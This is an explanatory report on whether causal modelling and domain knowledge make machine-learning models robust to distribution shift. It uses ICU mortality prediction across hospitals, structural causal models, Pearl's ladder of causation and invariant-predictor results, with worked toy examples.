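# Does domain knowledge make machine learning more robust? The causal-modelling case and the evidence from general-purpose models

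## What goes wrong when the data change, and what counts as domain knowledge?

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until it fits a set of past cases, the training data. People then use the model to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a photograph contains a dog or how likely a patient is to die in hospital. Models often do well on new cases from the same source as the training data and worse on cases from elsewhere. Researchers call any difference between the probability distributions of the training data and later data a distribution shift. The ability to predict well despite such a shift is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

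Researchers disagree about how to get that ability. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose notation most causal modelling now uses, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, hold with various colleagues that a model needs knowledge of how its data come about, above all of what causes what. Others point to large general-purpose models that generalise well although nobody told them anything about the subject at hand. The disagreement is about domain knowledge, meaning whatever people know about a subject apart from the training data. Many papers also use "domain" for a single source or setting of data, such as a hospital, a region or a year, which this report calls an environment.

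Intensive care illustrates the problem well because hospitals everywhere measure much the same things. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) used 28 measurements from each patient's first day in intensive care to train six kinds of model to predict death. They tested each model in a Boston hospital and a Dresden hospital, and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived (100 is perfect, and guessing gets 50). The models trained in Boston scored between 6.1 and 10.2 points lower in Dresden. This loss, the score in the training environment minus the score in the new one, is the shift gap. The gap can be much larger. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports a mortality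 model trained on Boston data that scored 94 on Boston data, 87 on a Swiss database, 83 on an American one and 49 in Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing.

### The assumption behind ordinary training

Suppose that one fixed probability distribution P(X, Y) generates every patient, where X stands for the measurements and Y for the outcome, and that each patient is a fresh draw, unaffected by the others. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. What a hospital wants is a function f with a small risk R(f), the average error over all the patients that P could produce. Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody knows P. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the obvious substitute: choose the f with the smallest average error on the m training records,

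R_train(f) = (1/m) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

ERM is ordinary training, and it comes with a guarantee. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give a standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the chosen class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_train(f) + √[ (h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m ].

Here h, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of points that functions in the class can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three suitably placed points and never for four, so h is 3. For a linear rule on 28 measurements h is 29. Put in the 55,832 Boston training records that Bohlen and colleagues used, with δ at 0.05, and the square root comes to about 0.07. The error rate on future Boston patients will then, with 95% probability, exceed the training error by at most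 seven percentage points. (This is a loose promise where only 7.3% of patients die, but it tightens with more data. Ten times the records would bring the root down to about 0.025.)

The proof of the bound requires the training records and the future patients to come from the same distribution, P. If Dresden's patients come from another distribution, we can't use the bound to predict the error there, however many records Boston collects. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen put it, "all bets are off." A model can still work without the guarantee, and most of what the Boston models had learned did carry over, but nobody could have known this from Boston's data.

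### How hospital B can differ

The distribution P(X, Y) can be written as P(X) × P(Y | X), where P(X) describes what patients are like and P(Y | X) describes how their risk depends on those characteristics. It can also be written as P(Y) × P(X | Y). Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. Inputs often differ between sites. The average recorded share of oxygen in the air that patients breathe, for example, was 54.7% in Boston and 30.7% in Dresden. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared one Swiss and two American databases and found that 18 to 29 of 48 time-varying measurements differed significantly between any two of them. With 216,536 stays, almost any difference is statistically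 significant, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. Seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount between the two American databases, compared with 16 and 18 between the Swiss database and each American one.

A model that has learned P(Y | X) exactly remains correct under covariate shift, because that relation does not change. Most models only approximate it, and ERM makes the approximation most accurate for the kinds of patients most common in the training data. Bohlen and colleagues found that the risk of death was lowest at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats a minute and higher on either side. Logistic regression, which can only fit a straight trend here, might predict well at a hospital where most patients have fast heart rates but poorly at one with many slow ones. The standard fix is to weight each training record by P_B(x)/P_A(x), so that patients typical of hospital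 B count for more. This requires only measurements from B, not outcomes, but it cannot help with kinds of patients that A never admitted.

In label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes but P(X | Y) does not. Patients with the same outcome look alike in both hospitals, but a larger share die in one. The death rate was 7.3% in Boston and 5.7% in Dresden. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which appears in *Shift Happens* (2021) as the Prior Probability Adjuster. If label shift were the only change, one would multiply the odds from the Boston model by (5.7/94.3) ÷ (7.3/92.7), about 0.77, and a predicted risk of 30% would become 25%. Outcome rates can differ much more between sites, as in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, where 27 of 103 cases were malignant at one site, 36 of 78 at another and 447 of 449 at a third. Label shift cannot explain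 the loss of AUROC in Dresden, because AUROC compares patients who died with patients who survived, and it does not change if both groups look as they did before.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) itself, so the same measurements imply a different probability of the outcome. The oxygen reading is also an example. Models from Boston associated a lower reading with more deaths, while models from Dresden associated it with fewer. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that recording practice explains this, since Dresden probably enters 21%, the oxygen content of room air, for patients who are not on a ventilator. Albumin, a blood protein, had much the same distribution in both hospitals, yet its learned relation to death reversed, so a check on the inputs alone would have missed the change. Treatment can also cause concept shift, as when one hospital treats a warning sign earlier and fewer of its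 patients with that sign die. Reweighting does not correct concept shift, so hospital B generally has to collect outcomes of its own.

When a model moves to a new setting in practice, these kinds of shift occur together. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the loss of accuracy between them by first changing P(Y | X) while holding the distribution of inputs fixed, then changing the distribution of inputs while holding P(Y | X) fixed, and measuring the loss at each step. The terminology is less settled than the mathematics. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, reduce the longer lists in the literature to these three kinds, while *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for what most papers call concept shift.

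Telling the kinds of shift apart can require domain knowledge. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, suggests, as a rule of thumb, assuming covariate shift where the inputs cause the target and label shift where the target causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. The choice of correction therefore depends on a belief about causes.

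### Writing causes down

A structural causal model makes such beliefs explicit. It has one equation per variable, and each equation gives that variable as a function of its direct causes (its causal parents) and a noise term. Death has no symptoms that a model could read in advance, so let the two hospitals predict the severity of sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection. Weak immune defences W make sepsis S worse, and sepsis raises the lactate L in the blood:

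W → S → L

A toy version, in arbitrary units measured from the average patient, might be

W := U₁
S := 2W + U₂
L := S + U₃

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign := marks a one-way assignment. Lactate takes its value from sepsis, and rearranging the third line to give S in terms of L would be good algebra and bad medicine. Each line is a mechanism. Lactate, an effect of the target that serves as an input, is an anti-causal feature. The independence of the noise terms is a substantial assumption, because it rules out hidden confounders, which are unmeasured common causes of an input and the target. An unrecorded illness that worsened sepsis and also raised lactate by its own route would break it.

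An intervention changes one mechanism from outside and leaves the others as they were. Pearl's notation for setting lactate to 3 is do(L := 3). This intervention replaces the third line with L := 3 and removes the arrow from S to L. Among patients observed to have a lactate of 3, the expected severity is 2.5, because high lactate is evidence of severe sepsis. After do(L := 3) it is 0, the population average, because setting someone's lactate gives no evidence about the sepsis and, in this model, does not affect it. Setting a cause of severity does affect it. Under do(W := 1), average severity and average lactate both rise to 2, while the equations for S and L stay the same.

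*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) also counts "soft" changes as interventions. These alter a function or its noise instead of fixing a value. Suppose hospital B's laboratory uses a method that reads 3 units higher, so that L := S + 3 + U₃. Nothing about the patients has changed, but a lactate of 3 now goes with an expected severity of 0, where in hospital A it went with 2.5. A model trained in A would learn that severity ≈ 5/6 of lactate. That rule combines all three equations, so a change to any one can make it inaccurate.

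On this view, a new environment is an old one after some possibly unrecorded interventions. Real hospitals do differ in how they obtain lactate values, which were missing for 40% of Boston's patients and 0.3% of Dresden's. The graph also shows that whether a change counts as covariate shift or label shift depends on the model as much as on the hospital. If hospital B admits more patients with weak defences, only the first equation changes. This is covariate shift for a model that uses W, but label shift for a model that uses only lactate, because sepsis is now worse on average and its effect on lactate is the same. The case for causal modelling relies on the assumption that a real change of environment alters only a few equations.

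### How knowledge gets into a model

Domain knowledge enters earliest, and least visibly, through the choice of variables, as when someone decides that 28 measurements are worth having. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the list of measured variables already encodes significant prior knowledge, and this is true for plain ERM as well as causal methods. Domain knowledge also includes knowing how the data came about. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and recruited university students as healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet, but it would have been useless on real patients.

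A causal graph is a more explicit contribution, and it can guide which inputs to use or which correction to apply. Experts can often decide which way an arrow points by asking what would change if they altered one of the variables. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) propose testing this by editing an image digitally. If the edit could have changed the label, the image causes the label. A photograph of a skin lesion causes the dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious". The same photograph does not cause the biopsy result, which stands in for the disease behind the lesion's appearance, so in that case the arrow runs from label to image.

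Equations of motion are much more informative. If dx/dt = f(x) describes the mechanism of a system, its present state determines its immediate future, and we can work out the effect of disturbing it. Schölkopf and colleagues treat such equations as the gold standard, purely statistical models as the least informative, and causal models as somewhere in between. However, a person usually has to come up with the equations. Physics has many of them, but Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that mechanistic models are usually unavailable for medical data.

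Symmetries are knowledge about what makes no difference, and an engineer can build them into a model's architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so if it can detect a feature in one corner, it can detect it in another. Engineers can also put this knowledge into the training data. Rotating a picture of a skin lesion doesn't change the diagnosis (an invariance), so the rotated copy is a legitimate extra training example. If a radiologist has outlined a tumour on a scan, the outline has to rotate with the scan (an equivariance). Castro and colleagues call adding such examples, known as data augmentation, a powerful way of "injecting domain knowledge".

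Simulation goes further and generates the examples, so it is only as good as the simulator. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on other images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

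### Every learner has a bias

A learner cannot rely on data alone. Leibniz observed that however ink blots fall on a sheet of paper, some equation will pass through all of them. Similarly, countless functions fit Boston's records perfectly but disagree about the next patient. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these functions. It may be a limit on the class of functions, as in the bound above, a prior probability over functions, or a side effect of the training procedure. Without some inductive bias, ERM can fail even on i.i.d. data.

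Handling a shift requires a further assumption about how the new environment relates to the old one. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a world where the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped but the pictures stay the same. No number of unlabelled pictures could distinguish that world from today's, so no method could adapt to it without labels. Anyone who expects a model to work in hospital B is assuming that the labels have not changed in this way.

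The bias need not contain any medical knowledge. Bohlen and colleagues gave their models none explicitly, yet when the models were tested in Dresden, the simplest, logistic regression, lost the fewest points and a neural network lost the most. A moderately flexible model, which adds up one curve per measurement, scored best there. This evidence comes from only two hospitals, but it shows that a generic restriction can help. The dispute is therefore over how specific the bias must be and who supplies it. The causal camp wants a specific bias, either a graph or a set of mechanisms. People must supply it, or at least make the assumptions used to find it. Their opponents expect a weak, general bias to be enough if the data are sufficiently large and varied.

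## What do Pearl, Schölkopf and colleagues claim?

Pearl and Schölkopf's group agree that a model that has learned only statistical patterns is unreliable once conditions change. They disagree about where the missing knowledge should come from. Pearl wants people to write down how the data arise and let machines estimate the quantities. Schölkopf and colleagues hope that machines can find most of the causal structure themselves, given a few assumptions that apply to any subject. Many of Pearl's claims are about things other than robustness, such as explaining results to people, and need separate evidence.

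### The ladder of causation

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) compares machine learning with natural selection. Learning systems adjust their parameters to a stream of inputs, much as evolution adjusted the eyes of eagles over millions of years. Humans developed eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand years, which Pearl attributes to a mental model of their surroundings that they could alter in imagination, and which a system that merely fits data lacks.

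Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest is association, with questions such as "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" A conditional probability, P(y | x), answers these. The second level is intervention, with questions such as "What happens if we double the price?" The answer is P(y | do(x)), which we may not be able to work out from past sales, because the shop may have raised its prices for reasons that also affected demand. The highest level is counterfactuals, such as "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Answering that means working out what would have happened to the same person without the aspirin. Pearl's main claim is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

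The toy model of weak defences W, sepsis S and lactate L, with S := 2W + U₂ and L := S + U₃, gives answers at all three levels. The first two are the expected severities already given for a lactate of 3, which are 2.5 if doctors observe it and 0 if they set it. A counterfactual question is how ill a patient with W = 1, S = 3 and L = 4 would have been with average defences, W = 0. The equations imply that U₂ and U₃ were both 1 in her case. With those values kept and W changed to 0, her severity would have been 1 and her lactate 2. No experiment could measure this directly, since nobody can rerun her illness with different defences.

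To see why records alone cannot reach the level of intervention, suppose that the noise is normally distributed and a hospital has recorded only severity and lactate. Now take a rival model in which lactate worsens sepsis:

L := V₁
S := (5/6)L + V₂

where V₁ has variance 6 and V₂ has variance 5/6. This model produces exactly the same joint distribution of severity and lactate as the original. Yet under do(L := 3) the expected severity is 2.5 in the rival and 0 in the original. A million more records would fit both equally well. Something else has to decide between them, such as a trial in which doctors lower lactate, or a doctor's knowledge of physiology.

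*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formalised the ladder, and Pearl now calls the ladder's main claim a theorem. Some researchers had objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it tries to avoid overfitting. Pearl replied that the objective makes no difference as long as the system optimises some property of the observed data. In *Causal Inference (CI)*, a review of the year on his blog, Pearl (2023) still said that data-fitting methods could never acquire these abilities. But the theorem concerns the information a system has, whatever kind of machine it is, and that information can arrive in more than one way. In an interview, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, he accepts that the restrictions no longer hold for systems trained on text, because text can contain information about interventions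 and counterfactuals.

### What the person supplies and what the data supply

Pearl calls for learning guided by both data and "man-made models of how data are generated". In his procedure for combining them, a person states a question and draws a causal graph. An algorithm then uses the graph to derive a formula that would answer the question if the data were available, or reports that no such formula exists. Fitting to data begins only after this step.

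An invented example shows how much the graph contributes. A hospital records whether each patient took a drug (X), recovered (Y) and had low blood pressure (Z), as half of them did. Overall, 58% of the patients who took the drug recovered, against 72% of those who did not. But within each blood-pressure group, the patients on the drug did better: 50% against 40% among those with low pressure, and 90% against 80% among the rest. Both comparisons are correct. They differ because 80% of the patients with low pressure took the drug, and only 20% of the others did.

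If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients whose pressure was already low, then blood pressure affects both treatment and recovery. The graph then yields the formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

which averages the groups according to their share of all patients. Giving everyone the drug would lead to 70% recovering, and giving it to no one would lead to 60%. But suppose that the drug itself lowered the pressure. Then the raw comparison is the right one, and the drug does harm, with 58% against 72%. The records are identical in the two cases. Pearl points out that a graph like this one, with an arrow between every pair of variables, has no consequences that anyone could test against the data, so the answer depends entirely on the assumptions. Anyone who knows whether the nurses measured blood pressure before or after the drug can resolve the matter.

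This is also a case of distribution shift. If hospital B gives the drug to every patient, its recovery rate will be 70% or 58%, depending on the graph. Pearl still sees a large role for machine learning, because P(y | x, z) is hard to estimate with many variables, and he says that deep learning excels at this. In 2020 he added that once a causal model guides the analysis, algorithms that nobody can interpret can safely handle the prediction.

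### Pearl on robustness

In 2019 Pearl listed three obstacles for AI, the first being adaptability, or robustness, followed by explainability and the lack of any grasp of cause and effect. He holds that a machine trained in one environment will not do well in another "unless the changes are localized and identified". In 2018 he wrote that robustness requires a causal model of the environment, and in 2019 he limited this claim to robustness "in its broadest form". Researchers in the field now often link robustness to causality. For example, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, include robustness to distribution shift among the reasons AI needs reliable causal conclusions, and cite Pearl's 2019 article for this point.

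His reason is that a change in the observed associations does not reveal which mechanism changed. Suppose hospital B sends only its lactate readings, and they average 3 units higher than hospital A's. The cause may be the laboratory method from the earlier example, in which case a reading of 3 corresponds to an expected severity of 0. Or B's patients may have defences that are 1.5 units weaker on average, in which case the same reading corresponds to an expected severity of 3. The readings have the same distribution either way, and the rule learned in hospital A predicts 2.5, which is wrong in both cases. Asking the laboratory about its method would help more than collecting another year of readings. Pearl's remedy is the do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the right correction from a graph that marks what differs between the environments.

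The argument is much weaker if hospital B also records severity. Ordinary retraining on a few hundred of its patients would then pick up how lactate relates to severity there, without a graph. Pearl doesn't always allow for this. In October 2020 the statistician Ying Nian Wu wrote to him that causal models also make predictions for data from a different distribution, which is the aim of transfer learning, where what a model has learned in one setting is reused in another. Pearl replied, in an exchange he published on his blog, that the work on transfer learning had been "futile" because nobody can accomplish the task with non-experimental data, "shifting or not".

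This claim is too strong. If only the inputs have changed, or only the frequency of the outcome, the corrections described in the previous section work with non-experimental data. They do need an assumption about what stayed the same, but the ladder supports at most the claim that such an assumption is needed. Pearl himself wrote in 2019 that the theoretical limits of model-free learning do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where interventions and counterfactuals are secondary. Predicting deaths within one hospital is such a task. It becomes partly causal when the model moves to another hospital or doctors start to act on its predictions.

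### Three arguments against learning from data alone

Pearl (2021) opens *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* with a lecturer who told his audience that all knowledge comes from observed data, either through a person's own senses or through culture and genes. Pearl calls this view radical empiricism. Taken to its extreme, it would lead researchers to simulate evolution on a computer, starting with a network as simple as an amoeba and waiting for one as intelligent as Einstein to evolve. Pearl grants that radical empiricism may describe evolution correctly, but he thinks it is a bad research strategy for three reasons, which he labels expediency, transparency and explainability.

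Pearl's argument from expediency is that evolution is slow, whereas most machine-learning tasks call for quick reactions to new and sparse data. His example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when data came from unreliable and varied sources and people had to act mainly on prior models of how epidemics spread. Scientific knowledge also helps people decide which data to collect. In the blog post *Data versus Science* (2020), Pearl imagines a system that could attribute the disparities between Italy and China to differences in political leadership, the reliability of tests and honesty in reporting, adjust for them, and infer what to expect in Spain or the United States. This argument bears on robustness because a new environment usually provides few data. Its strength depends on how few, and on whether a model has already learned from many similar environments.

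Pearl uses "transparency" to describe how a system stores what it has learned. The system needs to store it in a compact form so that it doesn't have to rediscover it for every task, and that form limits the questions the system can answer. For instance, a sound wave and its spectrum contain the same information, but only the spectrum makes the frequencies explicit. The blog version of *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020) gives the example of a store of conditional probabilities, which can't be used to work out the effect of an action. This is the same limit that Pearl describes in his ladder of causation, and it matters for robustness only to the extent that a change of environment is an intervention.

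Pearl's case for explainability is that people who use the results to choose policies, make personal decisions or assign blame think in terms of causes and effects, so machines must deliver their inferences in those terms. This may well be right, but it gives no reason to expect better accuracy under a shift. A model with a clear causal explanation for each prediction could still be less accurate in Dresden than an opaque one.

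Pearl's favourite historical example fits this reading. Following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, he recounts that Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky far more accurately than the Greeks, with what amounted to black-box methods. The Greeks speculated about tubes of fire and an earth carried by turtles, but one of them, Eratosthenes, thought of measuring the earth's radius. Pearl believes that no Babylonian "curve-fitter" would have done so. In this story, having a model gave the Greeks the idea for a new experiment, but not better predictions.

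### Schölkopf and colleagues: causal models without the expert

Schölkopf and colleagues use a table to compare what four kinds of model can do. A physical model, usually a set of differential equations, can predict on i.i.d. data, predict under a shift or an intervention, answer counterfactual questions and provide physical insight. A structural causal model can do the first three, but they put a question mark against physical insight. A causal graphical model has the arrows, and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes, but no equations. It can predict under a shift or an intervention but cannot answer counterfactual questions. Answering one about the patient above would require her own noise terms, which the graph and distribution don't determine, because many different equations, each implying different noise, fit the same distribution. A statistical model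 can predict only on i.i.d. data, but it is the only one with a plain "yes" for learning from data. The other three have a question mark there.

The entries for shifts need some care. "Yes" holds if the causal model is correct and the shift is one that the model can represent as a change to its mechanisms. "No" means that a statistical model comes without a guarantee, since the Boston models did keep most of their accuracy in Dresden. The table also has a single column for shifts and interventions, and this is how robustness gets onto Pearl's ladder. If a new environment is an old one after some unrecorded interventions, then predicting there is a question about interventions. Schölkopf and colleagues accordingly replace the average error in one environment with the worst error over a family of them,

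R_OOD(f) = max over P′ in 𝒫 of E_P′[loss(Y, f(X))],

where 𝒫 contains every distribution that the permitted interventions on a causal graph could produce. Somebody has to say which interventions those are.

Pearl would ask an expert for the causal graph, whereas Schölkopf and colleagues describe causal learning as replacing expert knowledge with "weak and generic assumptions". One reason is that experts cannot help much with raw data. Pearl's examples have named variables, such as price or blood pressure, but a photograph consists of pixels, and no expert could draw a causal graph over those. Schölkopf and colleagues treat the photograph as a function of a few hidden causal variables, X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), which the system has to discover. In their example, a robot's finger moves and makes a cube fall. A great many pixels change, but only because the positions of the finger and the cube have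 changed.

The generic assumptions concern how causes work in any subject. One is that mechanisms are independent of each other, so that a change of environment usually alters only a few of them. Another is that noise simply adds to an effect, Y = f(X) + V, with V independent of X. For most functions and most kinds of noise, no equation of the same form then fits in the opposite direction, so records of two variables can reveal which causes the other. (A straight line with normal noise is the known exception, which is why nobody could settle the direction between sepsis and lactate earlier.)

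Data from several environments help too, because whatever stays the same across them is a clue to the causal structure. This conflicts with Pearl's "shifting or not", although Schölkopf and colleagues quote in support his earlier remark that methods for discovering causes may work best in studies "conducted under slightly varying conditions".

They also hope that two learning methods can take over some of the expert's work of choosing and collecting variables. In meta-learning, a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. If each environment counts as a task, a system with the right causal parts should have to relearn only the part that changed. In self-supervision, a system learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting a missing piece of an image from the rest. Neither method requires medical knowledge, and people who doubt the need for domain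 knowledge cite both as evidence for their view.

Schölkopf and colleagues consider the objection that one could simply train a huge model on all possible interventions. They reply that nobody can check in advance whether the training data are varied enough, and that if they are not, the error under an unseen shift may be arbitrarily high. They add that a causal approach makes its assumptions explicit, and that a learner that ignores valid assumptions should do worse than one that uses them. They also argue that separate mechanisms should be easier to reuse in a similar environment.

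Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that causal learners also need variety in their training data. If the environments seen in training do not cover the possible ones, the additional error may again be arbitrarily large. Whether a causal learner does better is an empirical question, and in 2021 they had little evidence that it does. They listed "compelling evidence" of an advantage on real-world tasks as work still to do, noted that there was no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, and conceded that bigger models trained on bigger datasets could often beat the benchmarks in the short term.

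### Bias or framework?

Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher and one of Schölkopf's co-authors, wrote to Pearl in August 2020 in response to the blog version of the essay. He agreed that man-made models make sense when scientists already know a subject's structure well. But he said that babies under three have little or no formal knowledge, and that chimpanzees learn about causes and effects without a teacher. Engineers might also want a robot that learns without human theories, or an AI that finds theories humans lack. He added that human knowledge is sometimes wrong or incomplete. He argued that the learner in these cases still works from data, but from richer data that include the effects of its own and others' interventions.

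Pearl replied that causal modelling offers both knowledge about a particular subject and a "template" that holds such knowledge and is the same for every subject. He wrote that a baby and a chimpanzee given the same stimuli will come to understand the world differently because the baby is born with the richer template. A researcher who wants a machine to discover causal structure should therefore study the template first, he argued, since it is hard to find a needle in a haystack without ever having seen a needle. Bengio agreed and said he would class the template as an inductive bias.

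Pearl did not accept the label "inductive bias" for causal reasoning. In the 2021 version he asks whether causal reasoning is a variant of machine learning, perhaps a special kind of inductive bias, or whether machine learning supplements causal inference, and he takes the second view. In his 2023 review he still complained about attempts to "dismiss" causal inference as a kind of inductive bias.

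Part of this dispute is about words, since Pearl's template is an inductive bias in the broad sense used earlier. But his complaint has some substance, because most inductive biases could not replace the template. A preference for smooth or simple functions cannot distinguish between the two sepsis models, which are equally smooth and simple. The bias has to include an assumption about interventions. Bengio's position is compatible with this, and the paper he wrote with Schölkopf consists largely of proposals for such assumptions.

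In Pearl's approach, a person supplies the causal graph and machine learning estimates the terms in the formula, whereas Bengio and Schölkopf also require the machine to find the variables and the arrows. In *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning*, Pearl (2020) calls for combining data with domain knowledge, common sense, concepts passed on by culture and innate causal templates. Only some of these additions are domain knowledge. The innate templates are not, and neither are the weak assumptions of Schölkopf and colleagues.

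Different evidence would therefore count against the two positions. Suppose that a general-purpose model stayed accurate in one new hospital after another, although nobody had given it medical knowledge or data from those hospitals. This would count heavily against Pearl's claim that robustness requires a man-made model, but not against his claims about explanation, blame or the effects of untried policies. Schölkopf and colleagues could reply that the model had learned the causal structure from varied data, much as they had hoped. No such result could count against them unless they can say beforehand what a model without that structure would get wrong.

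## Why should a predictor built on causes survive a shift?

The causal case begins with a choice about how to write down a probability distribution. Just as P(X, Y) splits into two factors in two ways, a joint distribution over several variables splits in many ways into one conditional distribution per variable. If the data come from a structural causal model without loops, and its noise terms are independent, one of these splits follows the arrows:

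P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

Schölkopf and colleagues call this the causal factorisation. Each factor is a mechanism.

A simplified version of the sepsis model shows why the choice matters. Let X₁ stand for weak defences, Y for the severity of sepsis and X₂ for lactate. X₁ is normally distributed with variance 1, and

Y := X₁ + U
X₂ := sY + V

where U and V are independent normal noise with variance 1, and s measures how strongly severity moves the lactate reading. The causal factorisation is P(X₁) P(Y | X₁) P(X₂ | Y), and s appears only in the last factor. Now split the same distribution in another order, P(X₂) P(X₁ | X₂) P(Y | X₁, X₂), and let s go from 1 to 2. The variance of X₂ rises from 3 to 9, the expected X₁ for a given X₂ goes from X₂/3 to 2X₂/9, and the expected Y goes from (X₁ + X₂)/2 to (X₁ + 2X₂)/5. One change in the laboratory has altered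 all three factors. The last of them, P(Y | X₁, X₂), is the one that ordinary training on all the inputs estimates.

### From mechanisms to a stable prediction

Schölkopf and colleagues' principle of independent causal mechanisms assumes that mechanisms neither influence nor inform each other. No influence means that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, so P(altitude) differs, but air cools with height in much the same way in both, so P(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same. P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature) lack this stability. No information means that knowing one mechanism does not help anyone guess another. Schölkopf and colleagues formalize this in terms of compression. If each mechanism is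 encoded as a string of bits, compressing the strings together should save no space over compressing them separately.

Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes of distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, formalize this as the assumption that each new environment changes at least one mechanism but not all of them. They prove that if one variable causes another and either mechanism changes, the distribution of the effect and the distribution of the cause given the effect both change, barring exact coincidences. One can therefore identify the cause by comparing two environments, provided that only one mechanism changed.

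The hypothesis limits how many mechanisms change but not which ones. In the lactate model, it allows the equation for Y to change as readily as the equation for X₂. It may also assume too few changes between hospitals, since Boston and Dresden differed in several ways at once.

Suppose the target's own equation stays the same while other parts of the system change. The target Y still equals the same function of its causal parents plus noise from the same distribution, so P(Y | parents) is the same in every environment. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and credits the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who published it in 1943. A predictor that uses only the parents is therefore an invariant predictor. It faces at most covariate shift, even if the full set of inputs undergoes concept shift.

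### The example in numbers

Train on data with s = 1. Knowing only X₁, the best prediction of Y is X₁ itself, which misses by U and so has a mean squared error of 1. Lactate is a second reading of Y with noise of the same size, so least squares on both inputs weights them equally. It predicts (X₁ + X₂)/2, with an error of 0.5. In an environment with a different s, that prediction misses by

Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = ½(1 − s)X₁ + ½(2 − s)U − ½V,

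which has mean square [(1 − s)² + (2 − s)² + 1]/4.

| s in the new environment | Least squares, trained at s = 1 | Causal predictor, X₁ | Least squares, retrained in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The causal predictor has the same error in every row and is the better choice only when s is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62. The predictor that relies on lactate would still have the lower error if the effect of sepsis on lactate halved or doubled. A reversal like the one in the first row is extreme, though the learned relation between albumin and death did reverse between Boston and Dresden. If hospital B can supply outcomes for retraining, the last column applies, and the causal predictor never does better.

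The argument for the causal predictor is strongest when nobody can tell what s will be. At s = 0 lactate is pure noise, and no predictor can have an error below 1. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1 over any family of environments that includes s = 0. The causal predictor has an error of exactly 1 throughout the family, so no predictor has a lower worst-case error. If the family also includes arbitrary interventions on both inputs, X₁ is the only linear predictor that achieves this minimum. If X₂ has any nonzero weight b, an intervention that sets X₂ to a huge value c produces an error of roughly b²c². Any weight on X₁ other than 1 fails in the same way when an intervention sets X₁ to a huge value.

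For linear models in general, the result is

b_causal = argmin over b of max over P′ in 𝒫 of E_P′[(Y − Xᵀb)²],

where 𝒫 contains every distribution that interventions on the inputs can produce. The causal coefficients are the solution to a minimax problem: they minimise the maximum error. If 𝒫 contains only the training distribution, the same formula gives ordinary least squares. This is the view of causality that gives Meinshausen's *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (2018) its title. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a version for any set of inputs that leaves the target's conditional distribution unchanged, whether or not those inputs are its causes.

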